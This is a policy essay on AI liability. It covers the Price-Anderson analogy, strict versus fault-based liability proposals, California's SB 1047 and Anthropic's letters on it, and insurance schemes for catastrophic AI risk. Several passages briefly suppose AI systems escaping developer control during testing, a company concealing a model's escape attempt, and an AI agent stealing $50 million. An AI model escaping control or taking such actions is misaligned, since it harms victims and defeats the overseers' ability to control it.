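
### The Price-Anderson Act

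Van der Merwe and colleagues mentioned the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 only as an example of a statute that changes liability for one industry, but Weil thought they were suggesting it as a possible model for AI. The comparison is still useful because the Act deals with nuclear power, whose worst accidents could cost more than any operator can pay.

As Weil describes the bargain, Congress capped nuclear power companies' liability for an accident and required them to carry insurance up to the cap. The public bears the risk of any damage beyond that. Separate safety rules, which Congress strengthened in 1974, govern how the companies run their plants.

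A hypothetical version for AI shows why he objected. Suppose a system has a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the law caps its developer's liability at $10 billion and requires insurance for that amount.

| Developer's worth | Expected loss without the law | Expected cost with the law |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $200 million | $20 million |

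The law gives the small company ten times as much reason to be careful and the large one a tenth as much. Neither pays close to the $2 billion of expected harm. Large companies build most frontier systems, so a limit of this size would probably weaken deterrence where it is most needed.

Weil accepts that strict regulation can make nuclear plants safe, although he thinks it has almost entirely stifled the industry. But he wrote that no set of rules could ensure AI safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability. He therefore wanted developers or their insurers to bear the risk of catastrophe.

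Supporters of a ban could accept his premise and reach a different conclusion. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, a company can't build a safe one just because it faces damages. The threat of damages can give the company reason to wait, or to pay for research while it waits, but the company still decides when to go ahead.

### The gaps Weil left to other policies

Weil gave open-weight release as an example of something that can cause harm lawsuits can't address. If Meta published a model's weights and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But if Chinese laboratories learned from the model and caught up, OpenAI rushed in response, and its next system injured people, no court would hold Meta liable for those injuries. Weil thought governments might need to regulate open release directly.

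Liability also works poorly across national borders, because a developer can move to a country where victims have fewer rights. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's court judgments would help a great deal, but Weil doubted that it was feasible. Private lawsuits would also become less effective if a government took over AI development, though he added that the same is true of most regulation.

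A company may also be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its model, however much it would owe afterwards. For this problem, Weil accepted security rules and direct government help. He was also open to public funding for safety research and to antitrust exemptions that would let companies agree to slow down.

These concessions bring the two sides fairly close on open release and security. They differ mainly over the decision to build and release a new system. Weil would let developers decide and charge them for the risk, while van der Merwe and colleagues would impose minimum precautions on all developers, including those confident that their systems are safe.

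### Legal duties instead of strict liability

Other critics thought safety advocates were asking for the wrong kind of liability. In 2024 Cecil Abungu co-wrote a post for the Effective Altruism Forum called *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*. It advised researchers to work out which developer failures should lead to liability, and to turn good safety ideas into legal duties.

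Abungu argued that it was unfair to hold developers liable when they had taken every available precaution, since nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. But when a careful developer's system injures a bystander, someone has to bear the loss, and the bystander had no say in building the system. Abungu was more convincing in distinguishing AI from dynamite and wild animals. Their dangers were familiar before judges imposed strict liability, whereas experts still disagreed about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

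The political argument was that strict liability had less than a 15% chance of success and that advocates should choose proposals with more than a 40% chance. These figures were guesses, but some evidence supported them. The Future of Life Institute (2022) had asked the European Union for strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI, and the European Parliament had recommended it for some systems, but the European Commission's draft directive used fault-based liability instead.

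Abungu preferred a fault-based system in which developers must prove they were not at fault. The Future of Life Institute had recommended much the same for less dangerous AI systems. Van der Merwe and colleagues had also suggested possible duties, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and protecting their weights from theft.

Suppose an AI agent steals $50 million from a supplier. If the developer skipped an important test, reversing the burden of proof helps the supplier, who has no access to the developer's records. But if the developer can show that it ran every known test, it owes nothing. Under strict liability, it would owe $50 million in both cases.

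Legal duties suit dangers that engineers know how to reduce. When nobody knows how to reduce a danger, the only useful duty may be not to build the system, and enforcing that duty before any harm occurs would amount to a ban.

### Liability without agreement about the risk

By 2025 Weil was defending liability against people who wanted less state law of any kind. The House budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, supported a moratorium, partly because he thought judges and state governments lacked the expertise to apply liability consistently.

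In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) answered that this lack of expertise was a reason to prefer liability. Officials have to agree on how much risk is acceptable before they can write a safety rule or decide whether to approve a product. Under liability, a company that causes a $10 million injury owes $10 million whether or not anyone in government believes that AI could cause extinction.

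This works well for ordinary damages, but not for Weil's punitive damages, which depend on an estimate of the catastrophic risk. A legislature may also have to agree that AI is unusually dangerous before it passes strict liability, and Abungu's post had cited the lack of such agreement as a reason to expect failure.

Weil put more emphasis in 2025 on harm to third parties. Customers who dislike a chatbot's mistakes can switch to a competitor, but a person whose identity an AI agent steals may never have been a customer, so the market gives the developer little reason to protect them. Weil had helped design a Rhode Island bill to cover such cases. It would make the developer liable when an AI system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it.

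Frazier also worried that companies would face dozens of conflicting state laws. Weil argued that strict liability avoids this because it does not prescribe steps that could vary from state to state. He somewhat overstated the point, since states could still disagree about who pays, for which harms and how much, but companies would not need a different testing procedure in each state.

Weil held his position just as firmly in February 2026, when the Berkman Klein Center called liability the "central pillar of AI governance" in its description of his Harvard talk.

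### Strict liability at the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute has supported liability for years without treating it as a replacement for other controls. Its policy paper *Policymaking In The Pause*, which accompanied its 2023 pause letter, listed liability alongside audits, controls on computing power and national AI agencies. That November, Fernandez (2023) repeated the institute's call for strict liability for general-purpose AI in Europe and asked lawmakers to include open-source systems, in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*.

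In July 2026 the institute published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026). It would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The suggested threshold for a frontier developer is a training run of more than 10^26 operations, ten times the institute's 2024 example threshold for strict liability and licensing.

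The bill solves some of the problems in earlier proposals. Deaths, injuries and property damage would count towards the thresholds if they happen within twelve months, so a developer would gain less by arguing that one disaster was several. The bill would also cancel contract clauses that make smaller companies reimburse the developer, a practice Arnold had wanted Congress to limit in 2023.

The model bill would also go further than courts usually do on open weights. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that courts rarely impose strict liability on manufacturers for dangerous objects they have already sold. For five years, a developer that published its weights would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or modified version. This would cover Weil's example of the terrorists but not his example of the rival laboratories.

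The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, describes strict liability as a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. That is probably true for a disaster just above the threshold, since a hundred deaths at $10 million each would cost $1 billion, which a large developer can pay. But the bill doesn't require insurance or a minimum level of assets, and it doesn't include Weil's punitive damages, so the judgment-proof problem remains for much larger disasters.

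### Where the organisations stood

Groups that want a halt have said much less about liability. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, asks for a treaty that would stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. An international agency would approve training runs and deployments. PauseAI lists liability for crimes committed with AI further down its proposal, among "other measures that effectively slow down" development, along with a ban on training with copyrighted material.

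ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) asks the American government to require three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, data centres to run hardware capable of more than 10^17 operations a second, and companies to build applications on a licensed model. ControlAI, a non-profit concerned with the security risks of advanced AI, would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. Neither this response nor ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* mentions liability.

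The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a worldwide halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls this the "only sufficient response". If a halt is not yet politically possible, MIRI wants governments to begin with an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop AI development later.

| Organisation | Liability | Licences, pauses and bans |
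|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Strict liability for the most powerful systems (2022 to 2026) | Six-month pause (2023); licences (2023 and 2024) |
| Center for AI Policy | Strict liability above $100 million of damage (2023) | Supported the Hawley–Blumenthal licensing plan (2023) |
| Encode | Endorsed the AI LEAD Act (2025) | Supported federal licensing (2023) |
| PauseAI | Liability for crimes committed with AI, as a further measure (October 2024) | Global pause; approval of training and deployment (October 2024) |
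| ControlAI | Not mentioned (March 2025) | Three kinds of licence; ban on superintelligence (March 2025) |
| MIRI | Not mentioned (April 2026) | Global halt, starting with an off switch (April 2026) |

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was more concerned with rivalry between states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a system of deterrence in which countries would sabotage any rival's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI. Lawsuits would have little influence on such state projects, as Weil had recognised when he discussed nationalisation. The paper was not a statement of the center's policy on liability or licensing.

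### Why supporters of a halt give liability little weight

The organisations that want a halt mostly don't argue against liability directly, but their reasons for wanting a halt explain why they give liability so little attention. ControlAI wrote that if companies build artificial general intelligence, "we will all be dead". On that view, compensation would be useless, and the threat of having to pay it would help only if it persuaded every company not to build the system.

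Weil's near-miss damages are meant to make the threat come earlier. MIRI does not discuss his scheme in its summary, but warns that there is "no guarantee" of a warning shot before a catastrophe. If one does come, MIRI hopes to use it to persuade governments to halt development. But governments could use the off switch without waiting for an accident, while a court cannot award damages until someone has been hurt.

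Competition gives them another reason. PauseAI does not expect companies or countries to stop for long while their rivals continue, so it wants a treaty. Yudkowsky had said that Hanson's scheme might help if governments enforced it worldwide, and Weil conceded that liability alone does not solve international coordination. But a halt needs even more cooperation than a treaty on court judgments, so the coordination problem counts against national liability laws more than it favors a halt.

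MIRI wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that "nothing less than this", meaning a worldwide shutdown, would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. For people who believe that, a policy that makes developers somewhat more careful does not even partly solve the problem. PauseAI roughly treats liability as a policy that might still gain time.

A LessWrong essay, *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, shows how a payment rule could become as strict as a ban. It starts from the premise that people who want to risk others' lives for profit should pay them enough to make the risk acceptable. One reader saw a large loophole, since a developer could offer humanity a slightly bigger share of the wealth from superintelligence and pay nothing now.

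If developers had to pay for the risk of extinction in cash, in advance, at $10 million a life, the one in a million chance in Weil's example would cost them $80 billion, or $10 a person. The richest companies might manage that. A 1% chance would cost $800 trillion, or $100,000 a person, and no company could proceed.

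## How SB 1047 moved from duties before harm to penalties after it

In February 2024, a month after Weil published his plan for punitive damages, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on the most powerful AI models. The first version imposed duties on developers before any harm occurred and let the state fine those that broke them, even if the violation hurt nobody. The bill that the legislature passed in August kept most of the duties but let the state seek the largest fines only if a violation had caused harm or was about to. Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, had asked for a larger shift from duties before harm to penalties after it.

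### The first version

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), Wiener thought the largest existing models had used about a tenth as many. The bill also covered models that would perform about as well, since developers might later reach the same ability with less computation.

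The bill aimed to prevent these "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human
- other threats to public safety of similar severity

A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause one of these harms and the harm would be much harder to cause without such a model.

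Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, with a margin for error and for changes others might later make to the model. If it could, it certified this to the state under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it could still train the model, but it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety and security protocol that described its tests. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

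The bill let each developer judge its own model without first getting an authority's approval, so it did not require a licence. But it barred developers from starting training, or later from releasing the model, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A company that recognised such a risk would have had to pause, whatever its competitors did.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would write safety standards, review developers' yearly certifications, accredit private inspectors and advise the attorney general about violations. It would also publish anonymised reports of safety incidents.

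The attorney general could ask a court to fine a developer up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million, the maximum fines were $20 million and $60 million. The court could impose these fines even if no harm had occurred, but it could order the model deleted only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

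### Objections and changes in the spring

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill made training impossible because developers had to show that a model was safe before training it but could not test it until they had trained it. The committee replied in its analysis that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer only had to decide whether it could rule out the danger, and the committee expected that most would decide they could not and would go ahead with training under the bill's other duties. The committee agreed that much of the language was vague, partly because so many of the definitions used the word "reasonable".

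Safety advocates mostly supported the bill, and some wanted it stricter. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the center that Hendrycks directs. The Future of Life Institute asked for independent audits because it said large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It also wanted to drop the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, arguing that a developer running early tests could hardly predict how much damage a model might do. *Thoughts on SB-1047*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the bill reasonable overall and suggested minor changes.

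Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, endorsed the bill in these early months, when it still included the new agency and fines for violations that had not yet caused harm. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", and Bengio called the bill a practical way to make sure companies tested dangerous systems.

In March, the legislature amended the bill to protect developers that made an honest mistake about a model's safety, reported it promptly and stopped operating the model. In April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the safety certification a "limited duty exemption". The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. By June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence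 Models Act* (2024), the sponsors planned to remove the exemption, put the Frontier Model Division under a board and require outside audits from 2028.

### What the duty of care would have done in court

Californians could already sue a careless AI developer. The state's civil code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and it makes no exception for software companies. But a court hearing the first case about a frontier model would have to decide whether the developer owed a duty of care to strangers whom a criminal had used the model to injure, and what ordinary care meant in a field with few settled practices.

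The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), partly addressed both questions. It required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling" a critical harm. The phrase "materially enabling" covers misuse by someone else, and Arnold and van der Merwe and colleagues had both warned that developers might escape liability in such cases.

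The bill also listed evidence of reasonable care: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The February version had put much the same list in model jury instructions, which the Frontier Model Division was to draft for lawsuits by injured people. None of these factors was conclusive, so if every developer tested its models badly, a court could still find them all careless.

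Suppose criminals use a model to attack a group of hospitals and cause $600 million of damage. The developer had promised in its published protocol to test whether the model could help with such attacks, but skipped the test to meet a launch date. Under existing law, the hospitals might never learn about the test, and the developer would argue that the criminals alone were responsible. Under SB 1047, the hospitals could quote the protocol, and the attorney general could demand the unredacted version and the auditor's report. The hospitals would still have to show that the test would probably have prevented the attack.

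Only the attorney general could sue under the bill for a failure to take reasonable care. The hospitals would have to sue for ordinary negligence, which the bill still allowed, and use the violation as evidence. The bill therefore did not impose the strict liability that Weil and the Future of Life Institute wanted.

SB 1047 adopted some of the measures Arnold had recommended to Congress. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability onto customers, and a court could make affiliated companies pay if the group had structured itself to avoid liability. The second measure would stop a rich company from escaping liability by training its models in a subsidiary with no money. It would not help if the whole group was too poor to pay, and the bill did not require insurance.

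The attorney general could also seek compensatory damages, and punitive damages under California's ordinary rules. After a catastrophe, these damages would matter far more than the fines. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the first fine could be no more than $10 million, or 2% of the smallest property loss that counted as a critical harm.

### Anthropic's July letter

On 23 July, before the bill's text was final, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee. It said it would support the bill if the legislature adopted all of its amendments, and might support it if the legislature adopted only some. The company accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent one. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to penalise a developer for an inadequate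 safety plan before the plan had failed.

Anthropic argued in its letter that nobody yet knew what an adequate plan was. Its own safety policy, which it described as the first in the industry, was less than a year old. The company had spent months on the policy, with its chief executive taking part, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that state officials with no experience of building frontier models might well require precautions that did not work. It said detailed rules make more sense in mature industries, where best practice is known.

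This conflicted with the sponsors' case for the bill. Wiener had said that its duties followed best practices pioneered by leading developers, and Encode Justice had said much the same. Several companies had indeed adopted similar procedures, such as testing each new model for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when it crossed a threshold. But their agreement on these procedures didn't show that the procedures worked, because no developer could know from experience whether its tests would catch a model capable of helping to cause mass casualties.

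Anthropic proposed replacing most pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. A developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide its contents. If defects in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic described this as "mostly a way of strengthening and clarifying existing tort law".

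To justify liability for misuse, Anthropic's letter contrasted an AI model with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer is not to blame, because it could not realistically have prevented this. An AI developer, however, can train its model to refuse. Cowen had made a similar comparison between language models and email, but Anthropic, which would have to defend lawsuits over misuse, conceded that the comparison failed.

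The proposal still let the state act before harm occurred if a company failed to write, publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. The dispute was mostly about developers that wrote weak plans and followed them, which the state could not penalize before someone was hurt unless the danger was imminent.

The letter also included requests for the legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division, remove references to perjury, and allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Another request was for courts to order developers to lock a dangerous model away instead of deleting it, because deletion could destroy an extremely expensive asset.

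### Whether a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late

In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic suggested that the state stop deciding what companies must do to prevent catastrophes, which were "still hypothetical", and instead hold companies responsible for actual ones. Some readers of the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* (2024) at first questioned whether the letter was genuine, and one of them found the sentence containing this suggestion "particularly concerning".

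Other supporters of regulation had explained the worry, though the commenter did not. The Senate committee's analysis quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for New American Security, a think tank, who wrote that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". He pointed out that AI models improve and spread faster than governments make policy. Penalizing a developer after a pandemic might make other developers more careful, but it would not undo the deaths.

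Defenders of deterrence would answer that the threat of a penalty works before the catastrophe, but for very large harms the threat is too small because a developer can't pay more than it is worth. This is known as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion can spend $25 million on a precaution that almost removes a 0.2% chance of an attack killing 10,000 people. At $10 million a life, the attack would cost $100 billion, so the expected harm is $200 million. The developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

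- Society gains 0.2% of $100 billion, or $200 million.
- The developer can lose only what it owns, so it gains 0.2% of $10 billion, or $20 million, and skips the precaution.
- If skipping it also brings a certain fine of $10 million, the developer gains $30 million from the precaution and takes it.

Moving the fine to after the attack removes its deterrent effect, because by then the company has already lost everything. In this case, a fairly small penalty before harm deters the company more than an enormous one afterwards.

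But the state has to know which precaution to demand. If it requires a useless $5 million test, the developer will run it to avoid the $10 million fine, and nobody will be safer. This was Anthropic's strongest argument, and the company also feared that detailed rules would lock the industry into poor methods while researchers were still looking for better ones.

Anthropic's case was weakest on developers who did not believe in the danger. In its July letter, Anthropic presented deterrence as attractive to honest sceptics, who "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", though at their own peril. That choice would also put other people at risk. Weil had already conceded that liability alone would not worry a developer who dismissed extinction, so he wanted an insurer to check the developer's decision, a safeguard that Anthropic left out of its letter.

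The law also punishes other conduct that has not yet hurt anyone. A drunk driver who gets home safely can still lose their licence. Courts can judge drunk driving because they know what sober driving looks like, but Anthropic objected that nobody knew the equivalent for frontier AI. This uncertainty is a good reason for a state not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason to let a company choose a plainly inadequate plan, since a judge can recognise a very bad safety plan without knowing the best one.

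### The August amendments

Wiener accepted many of the requests. In a statement quoted by Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, he said he thought the bill now dealt with the "core concerns" of Anthropic and many other companies. The main changes were these:

| | Before the August amendments | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | The safety protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | The developer had to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
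| Penalties before harm | Large fines possible even if no harm had occurred | Percentage fines only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat; court orders still possible before harm |
| Perjury | Certification to the state under penalty of perjury | A signed statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury |
| New agency | Frontier Model Division | No Division; a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve certain rules made by the state's Government Operations Agency |
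| Auditing | Yearly outside audits from 2028 | Yearly outside audits from 2026, under state rules for auditors |

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care shifted the focus from what a developer can show to what it does. If nobody knows how to demonstrate that a very capable model is safe, no developer can give reasonable assurance, and a strict reading of that standard might keep the model off the market. A developer can still take reasonable care by using the best methods available. The old standard was more valuable to safety advocates who thought those methods were inadequate, because it might have worked as a pause.

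The final bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The equivalent rule in the February version had also applied before training, but the final rule did not cover training or reasonable testing. That is a loss for anyone who fears that a system could escape its developer's control before release. The final bill did require the developer to take reasonable care from the start and be able to shut the model down.

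Some of the amendments strengthened the bill. Audits would begin two years earlier, and court orders became easier to get. In February, the state could fine a developer before harm occurred but could get a court order only in cases of harm or imminent danger. By August this was roughly reversed, with orders available before harm and fines generally only after it. An order may be the better tool for a catastrophic risk because it can stop a release, while a rich company might treat a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business.

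The legislature also set the threshold for fines much lower than Anthropic had suggested. The company wanted to hold developers responsible for catastrophes, but under the final text, a violation that led to a single injury or a minor theft was enough for a percentage fine.

Hanson's readers had worried that a company would hide its own system's attempt to escape. SB 1047 required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including the theft or escape of a model's weights, even if nobody had been injured. But after August, a company that concealed an incident would face no percentage fine unless its violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The attorney general could get a court order, but only after someone discovered the violation, which the bill's protection for employees who reported violations would have made more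 likely.

### Anthropic's August letter

In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the new text as about halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's own version (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that the company now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but was not certain.

It gave three main benefits. Companies would have to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, which some had not done. They would know that the quality of a plan could affect their liability. They would have a reason to invest in the science of making AI safer as well as in making it more capable.

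Anthropic's remaining worries were mostly about powers that the state could use before any harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who would judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations, and Anthropic did not expect this to cause needless enforcement before harm. But it found the wording ambiguous and worried that auditors might neglect the bill's main safety aims if audits were badly run. It also thought the attorney general might overreach with court orders. The legislature had rejected several of Anthropic's smaller requests, including a longer deadline for reporting incidents and the removal of checks on large customers of cloud computing companies.

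In the letter, Anthropic estimated that serious misuse of AI might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three. If both estimates were right, the danger could arrive before anyone knew enough to write the rules. Anthropic proposed strengthening incentives in the meantime, and it now mentioned private regulators and regulation of insurance as alternatives to liability for catastrophes. Either could influence a developer before an accident, so Anthropic was not committed to waiting for one.

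It also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had underrated the harm of unnecessary burdens until very late. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a later California bill, it said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the amended text the next day by 30 to 9, according to an online encyclopedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In May, only one senator had voted against a version with a new agency and broader fines. The amendments may have prevented a larger loss of votes, but they did not satisfy most opponents, who had spent the summer campaigning against the bill.

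Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected to a threshold based on a model's cost and the computation used to train it in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

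The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Mowshowitz was harsher in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, calling Newsom's focus on use "the path of madness". He argued that the law has to deal with how companies develop dangerous models, because nobody can enforce limits on their use once people have them. He was objecting to Newsom's alternative, not to liability, which he later came to prefer to rules about training.

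In his stated reasons, Newsom objected to which models the bill covered, and coverage determined both who had duties before harm and who could be fined after it. He did not single out liability or reject duties before harm in principle, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His warning about false security fits the safety duties somewhat better than liability, since few people would feel protected merely because they could sue after a disaster.

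The August amendments could not have resolved this objection, which the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had raised in the spring when it wrote that smaller models could be riskier than large ones. The final bill moved further from what the coalition and Newsom wanted, because it now covered only models that passed the computing threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. (A cheaper model could still be covered if someone made it by spending more than $10 million to modify a covered one.) Newsom's reason for vetoing the bill would have applied equally to the February version, even though Wiener had since given up much of the power to fine developers before harm occurred.

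Newsom's stated reason may not have been his main one. Much of the technology industry opposed the bill, and companies had an interest in avoiding both lawsuits and safety duties. The veto message alone cannot show how much that opposition influenced him, or whether the lawsuits or the safety duties mattered more to the companies.

Newsom's stated objection, that SB 1047 overlooked small, specialised models, would have applied less to a liability-first law. Regulators need a threshold so that they don't have to inspect every small developer, but California's ordinary negligence rule already applies to a company of any size whose model injures someone. A law that strengthened this rule for all AI developers would have covered small, specialised models, but it would also have alarmed far more companies than SB 1047 did.

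## Compulsory insurance as a substitute for a regulator

SB 1047 would have required outside audits but not insurance, so a developer could have released a model without an insurer agreeing to share the losses from a catastrophe. Supporters of compulsory insurance want insurers to do much of what a regulator would. An insurer with its own money at risk has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more to cover a dangerous model and refuse to cover the worst ones, and officials would not have to write detailed safety rules.

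### How an insurer can control a developer

Suppose a developer wants $2 billion of cover against catastrophic accidents. Before agreeing, the insurer's engineers test the model and read the safety plan. They put the chance of a full claim in the coming year at 0.5%, so the expected claim is $10 million and the premium must be at least that. They think closer monitoring would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected claim to $4 million. If the monitoring costs $3 million a year and the insurer passes on the $6 million saving, the developer has a good reason to pay for it.

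The insurer could instead require the monitoring as a condition of cover, which works even when nobody can put a dollar value on the monitoring. The policy can also let the insurer audit the developer during the year and refuse a claim if the developer broke the terms. A deductible leaves some of the risk with the developer, who pays the first part of any loss.

These controls have to outweigh moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that if a company could pay for every accident and judged its risks correctly, liability alone would give it the right incentive, and insurance could only weaken that incentive. Insurance reduces harm only if the company was already careless for some other reason and the insurer reduces that carelessness by more than the policy adds to it.

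Studies that Trout cites suggest that insurance reduces harm mostly when it covers rare disasters. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

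Compulsory insurance can't substitute for a regulator if developers aren't liable for the harm they cause. A liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so an insurer has little to lose if courts won't hold the developer responsible. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) criticised the working group for suggesting that insurance without liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause.

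### Cover that grows with a model's abilities

Weil wanted the amount of compulsory insurance to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. To use hypothetical figures, the law might require $100 million of cover for an ordinary chatbot, $2 billion for a model that can break into well-defended computers, and $50 billion for one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

The scheme is partly liability because the insurer pays only when victims win claims, and the law does not tell the developer which precautions to take. It is also partly ex ante regulation because somebody has to test the model and decide how much cover it needs before anyone is hurt, and the developer may not deploy it without that cover. The developer probably shouldn't run the tests alone, since a slightly lower score could save it a very large premium.

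Developers could not meet the $50 billion requirement on the private market, so it would effectively ban any developer that needed a policy. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover across all its policies, which is twice the limit Weil had in mind but far below the cost of a pandemic.

Because Weil would let developers self-insure, the richest companies could release the biological model while a start-up with better safeguards could not. McCluskey had expected an insurance requirement to act as a ban that start-ups would get around, but under Weil's version the richest companies could be the ones to get around it.

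The requirement also applies only when a developer deploys a system, so it would not cover a model that escaped during internal testing, one of Trout's examples of a catastrophic accident.

### The government as insurer

Trout's 2024 plan would avoid the shortage of private cover by making the government the insurer. Developers of models above a certain level of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each large training run. In return, the government would indemnify them, meaning it would promise to pay their victims. The fee would compensate the government for a risk that Trout argued it already carries, because it can't credibly refuse to help the victims of a disaster or to rescue an important industry.

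An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and the survey of experts and developers would provide the probabilities. If the agency estimated the cost of a disaster at $1 trillion and the survey put its probability at 0.1%, that disaster would add $1 billion to the developer's fee. The developer would pay the fee whether or not anything went wrong. The government would fine companies that coordinated their survey answers and reward people who exposed them.

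The American government once charged nuclear operators for similar promises, with a fee based on a plant's maximum power output. Trout noted that an operator could lower the fee only by designing a smaller plant, not by running it more safely. His own fee, tied to computing power, has some of the same weakness, although progress in safety research could change the experts' answers and lower everyone's fees the next year.

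Trout would use the fees to help pay for safety research through quadratic financing. Developers choose projects to support, and the government adds more when many of them support the same one. In the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer alone gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The method favours research that several competitors find useful, although developers could abuse it by secretly funding each other's projects.

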